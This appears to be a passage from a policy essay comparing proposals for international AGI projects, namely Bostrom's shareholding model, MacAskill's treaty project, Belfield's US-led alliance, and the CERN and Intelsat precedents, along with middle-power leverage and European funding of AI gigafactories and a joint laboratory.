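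Bostrom calls the model incentive-compatible, meaning that the people whose cooperation it needs would gain from cooperating. Founders and investors would keep their companies, the US government would keep the tax revenue and the power to regulate, and foreign elites would have money at stake in the project's success. Private investors could provide the capital, and nobody would have to negotiate a treaty first. The model would also be a small change from today, since anyone with access to the stock market can already buy shares in Google's parent company. Anthropic's planned share sale would bring the world a little closer to it.

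Shareholders might have little control. In Bostrom's illustration, an ordinary share carries one vote and a founder's share 1,000. If a company had 999 ordinary shares and one founder's share, the founder would have just over half the votes. A country with 200 of the ordinary shares would get a fifth of the profits and a tenth of the votes.

Washington would also have to change how it treats foreign investment. Bostrom notes that American officials can block foreign investments on security grounds, cap them or restrict their voting rights. Since Washington limits the chips China can rent, it is unlikely to let China buy a fifth of the leading AI company.

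Even if it did, Bostrom thinks rivals would keep their own projects, because the United States could still refuse to export the best models. He expects shareholding to make them race a little less hard, and Roussel and colleagues' model offers a rough estimate of the effect. In the model, a follower far behind joins a mutual pause only if losing control of AI would be at least 3.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. If a 20 per cent stake let the follower keep a fifth of the prize after losing the race, that figure would fall to 2.9. This improvement depends on Beijing trusting Washington to keep paying dividends to a defeated rival.

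### An American-led alliance

Belfield would include NATO allies, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Australia in a joint project, along with companies such as Nvidia, ASML, TSMC, Google and OpenAI. Writing in 2024, he thought CERN was a poor model because AI has so many military uses. He preferred the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States leads, companies do the work, and allies get technology and contracts according to what they pay.

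He compared the partnership with a purely private project and a purely American government project. He ranked the partnership first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and protection against misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are one author's judgments. His case for American participation was more concrete, as he expected the largest training runs to need investments of hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, which allies could help to fund.

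Private money has since weakened that argument. Major American technology companies planned to spend more than $600 billion on data centres in 2026, according to The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories*, so allies would have to offer something those companies cannot just buy.

The F-35 programme also shows that junior partners have little protection. Turkey helped pay for the aircraft and made parts for it, but the United States removed Turkey from the programme in 2019 for buying Russian air-defence missiles. Other allies stayed because they had no comparable aircraft of their own. Many governments would probably accept similar terms for frontier AI, but it is less clear why the United States would offer them.

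### CERN and Intelsat as precedents

People use "CERN for AI" to mean very different things. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) distinguishes five concepts.

European governments founded CERN in 1954 to build machines that none of them could afford alone. Each member state has one vote on its council, whatever it pays. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. Members therefore had little to fear from each other's access, and the larger states gave up little by accepting equal votes.

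Sharing costs also makes sense for AI, at least for countries that cannot afford frontier development alone. But a country that leads in AI would give away military power by accepting equal votes and open publication, so those terms do not carry over. Bostrom adds that a laboratory with staff from all over the world would struggle to keep its models from being stolen.

The United States has never been a full member of CERN. In 1993 Congress cancelled an American collider that would have been larger than CERN's, after spending about $2 billion on it. Four years later the United States agreed to contribute $531 million to CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Rich countries may be more willing to share a facility once they have given up building their own, and American AI companies are far from giving up on building theirs.

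A laboratory that only studied safety would be easier to join. In a chapter for Chatham House, Elliot Jones describes one that would test models from different companies and publish methods for auditing them. It would depend on companies for access to their best systems, and might find problems only after those systems were in use. The country leading in AI would give up little by joining, but it wouldn't gain much control over its rivals.

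Intelsat is closer to what MacAskill and Bostrom have in mind, because it was a business as well as a treaty organisation. When it began in 1964, the American company Comsat held 61 per cent of it. Important decisions needed Comsat's votes plus another 12.5 percentage points, much like the 15 that Washington would need in MacAskill's project. New members could not reduce the American share below 50.6 per cent. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 limited each member to 40 per cent of the votes. Shares depended on how much each country used the network, and as other countries used it more, the American share fell to about a quarter by the mid-1980s.

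Negotiators of a joint AI project could copy Intelsat's early American majority, its votes weighted by investment and its fixed date for agreeing new terms. But the United States had a reason to share Intelsat that doesn't apply to AI. A satellite call to France needs a ground station in France, so every new partner made the network more valuable, whereas an AI model works without a foreign partner.

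Intelsat's members also renegotiated while the United States still needed them. MacAskill's permanent terms might be set as late as five years after AGI, when the United States might no longer need its allies. Allies would be wiser to write the later dilution of US control into the original treaty, though a country with superintelligence might ignore that too.

### What the middle powers control

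*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that has no frontier developer but can still influence how companies deploy their models. Several of these jurisdictions also control things frontier developers need.

| Asset | Main holders | What limits its use as leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | The Netherlands, with German lenses and lasers | The machines contain American parts, and those already delivered keep working for a time |
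| Advanced chip production | Taiwan | Taiwan relies on American weapons and American customers |
| High-speed memory chips | South Korea | South Korea relies on American troops and American customers |
| Capital | Gulf states, Norway, Japan | Investing in American companies is easier than building rivals to them |
| Energy and data-centre sites | Canada, Norway, Gulf states, Malaysia | The chips inside are mostly American designs |

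Withholding lithography machines would be a serious threat, but slow to take effect. It would reduce the number of chips that factories could make in future, but the United States would keep the chips it already had. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75 per cent. If AGI were a year away, the threat might come too late, so the Dutch would have to use it before most governments were frightened enough to support them.

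The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would also find it hard to combine their leverage, because each would risk American retaliation and could get a better deal by settling first. They are more likely to win chip supplies or guaranteed access to models than a veto over how Washington uses superintelligence.

Researchers are another possible asset. Abecassis and colleagues calculate that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. They hope a well-funded project could "call home" many of them. The figure counts everyone with ties to these countries, including people who left years ago for American salaries and computers, so it doesn't measure how many would return.

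### What a project would cost and who has paid

A project of middle powers would start far behind. Among the computing clusters that Epoch AI had recorded by October 2025, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips and the other G7 countries had about 79,000 combined. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028 and a single leading training run $6.6 billion. They caution that the method is unreliable, and some forecasts they cite are several times higher.

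Their blueprint says the infrastructure would cost tens of billions of dollars, but gives no total budget and names no government that would pay. Members would share a few core sites and contribute money, computing time, data or staff in return for guaranteed access to models at or near the frontier. The plan relies on better methods to make up for having less computing power, as DeepSeek did, but few projects have come even as close to the frontier as DeepSeek.

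*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out a more detailed European plan. The project would cost €30–35 billion over three years and develop trustworthy general-purpose AI, along with applications and hardware. Britain, Switzerland and Canada would be founding members alongside EU countries. Each country's voting power would depend partly on how much it invested, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority.

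European governments have committed some money, but mostly to data centres. When Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced the EU's "gigafactories" in February 2025, she described their model as CERN-like, according to The Decoder's *Europe's €200 billion AI bet signals a new era*. In July 2026 the EU invited bids for seven sites. It offered €10 billion of public money and hoped investors would add another €20 billion, according to McNeil's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026).

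Much of this money is not yet certain. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion was committed at the launch. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* says that most of the EU's own share depends on a 2028–2034 budget that governments have not agreed. Eighteen of the 27 member states have pledged about €3 billion, a third of it from Germany, but EuroZprávy.cz's *Česko a některé další státy EU poskytnou miliardy na centra pro AI* reports that they will start paying only once the sites are running. Governments are mostly backing bids in their own countries and have not agreed to build a model together.

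A smaller scheme comes closer to a joint project. On 2 December 2026 France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit laboratory. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports resources of more than €1 billion, including €800 million promised by private partners over five years in cash, computing time and engineering help. The seven governments are still studying whether to provide 100 million hours of chip time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously, or roughly a ninth of the chips in one large gigafactory.

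The laboratory plans to start in 2027 and work on simulation, new ways of training AI and models of the physical world. It has announced resources of around €200 million a year, about a fiftieth of what Petropoulos and colleagues want to spend. It could still show that European governments can run an AI laboratory together, which would make a larger one easier to propose.

### Dependence and free-riding

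Even a successful middle-power project would depend on the United States for most of its chips. The EU has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to equip the gigafactories. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that they assume continued access to American hardware. The US government could therefore slow the project if it became a serious competitor.

Buying American models instead leaves a country even more exposed. In 2026 the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading frontier model, for reasons of domestic cybersecurity. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues that officials barely considered the effect on allies. He still thinks allies' best chance is to negotiate for secure access, as he had previously advised, but now says this will not work in every scenario. In his view, a country that truly needs independence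 would have to copy the expensive methods that already work, and anything less is "sovereignty theatre". By that standard, the new European laboratory is a bet on other methods. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* favours such bets because probably no single middle power can match American spending.

Whether a country should help pay for a joint model depends largely on how likely it thinks it is to lose access to foreign ones. Suppose ten equal countries could build a model for 30, or 3 each. Their own model would be worth 5 to each of them, while a foreign one is worth 4 as long as access lasts. If *p* is the chance of losing access, the joint model adds 5 − 4(1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. That exceeds the cost of 3 only if *p* is above one half. The Fable 5 shutdown should have raised most governments' estimates of *p*, though perhaps not above one half.

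Each country would do better still if the others paid and let it use the result. Nine EU members have pledged nothing to the gigafactories, probably mainly because their budgets are strained. The Dutch government wrote in March that it had no room for the commitment, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*. The Netherlands later joined the new laboratory, which has so far asked states only to consider lending computing time.

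A project could discourage free-riding by reserving its best models for countries that pay, as Abecassis and colleagues suggest doing through licences. But it would be awkward for a European project to refuse a model to EU members that had not paid. It might be better to start only once enough countries had signed up to cover the cost, so that each country would know that staying out could stop the project.

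### Why the United States and China might stay out

A government that expects to reach AGI first has little reason to share it. In the earlier bargaining example, the leader could get 63 out of 100 by racing, more than the 52 per cent it would hold in MacAskill's project. If racing destroyed 30 per cent of the value instead of 10, it would get the leader only 49, and joining would make sense if the project avoided most of that damage. Washington might also value control over everyday decisions more than its share of the profits. Its main reason to join would still be fear of a race or of its allies, and it currently shows little of either.

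MacAskill thinks a joint project is more likely if American leaders expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. They might then accept limits in return for a larger lead. But the same belief could persuade them that advanced AI is too valuable to share, as SCSP's call for projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project suggests.

American companies would lose more than their government would. MacAskill's treaty bans frontier training outside the project, so if the project hired only one developer, the others would have to stop training frontier models. The project would let companies buy shares and would fund larger training runs than they could afford, which might satisfy the developer it hired. Bostrom replies that contract work is less attractive than running one's own business, and counts this as an advantage of his model. But the version of his model with a single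 AGI Corp has a similar problem, because that company would buy up its competitors or rely on the government to hold them back.

MacAskill's plan would offer China very little. Countries in good standing would receive 10 per cent of the shares, half divided equally among them and half by population. If every country qualified, China would get about 0.9 per cent. Even if it could also buy the entire 23 per cent on sale, it would have about 24 per cent, less than the 27 per cent it could expect from racing. It would also have to pay for those shares and give up its own frontier programme.

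An excluded China might therefore race harder, as MacAskill acknowledges. He replies that an allied project would have a larger lead, so it could slow down without being overtaken. But if Roussel and colleagues' model is right, that lead would also make China less willing to pause. Bostrom notes that China would have reason to race against a purely American project too. His point is a fair reply to people who prefer an American project, but not to those who want a deal with China first. Belfield would establish the partnership before seeking agreements with adversaries, but by then China might have less reason to trust it.

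### Too much power in one project

One project with a monopoly on AGI could give whoever controlled it power over everyone else. MacAskill lists this among his main doubts about an international project, along with slow and incompetent decisions. He replies that an American government project would be more dangerous than an international one, because allies would demand checks that a single country might not impose on itself. Under his draft, the members would also forbid the project from building an AI loyal to one country or person.

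Those checks depend on the physical means of enforcing them. The American half of the data centres would still be within reach of American forces, and a government planning to seize them would first try to disable the foreign shutdown switches. The allies' half would give them bargaining power, but only if they could run it without American engineers.

Sharing control also creates more places for secrets to leak. If each of nine founders had a 5 per cent chance of a serious leak in a given year, the chance of at least one would be 37 per cent. Splitting the encrypted weights among countries would help, because a thief would need pieces from several of them. But it would not protect research ideas, which staff carry in their heads, or a model while it is running.

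Bostrom argues that public shareholding would spread power more widely than nationalisation. He uses the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person owns everything. Worldwide share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. An AGI project owned equally by all Americans, and only by them, would score 0.96, because Americans are 4.2 per cent of humanity. The comparison is more useful for profits than for control, since a few founders could hold shares that outvote everyone else's.

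MacAskill's version with several competing companies would do more to prevent a monopoly and would need the least change from today. But a company with close competitors could not pause for long to fix a dangerous model, and avoiding that problem was his main reason for wanting a single project.
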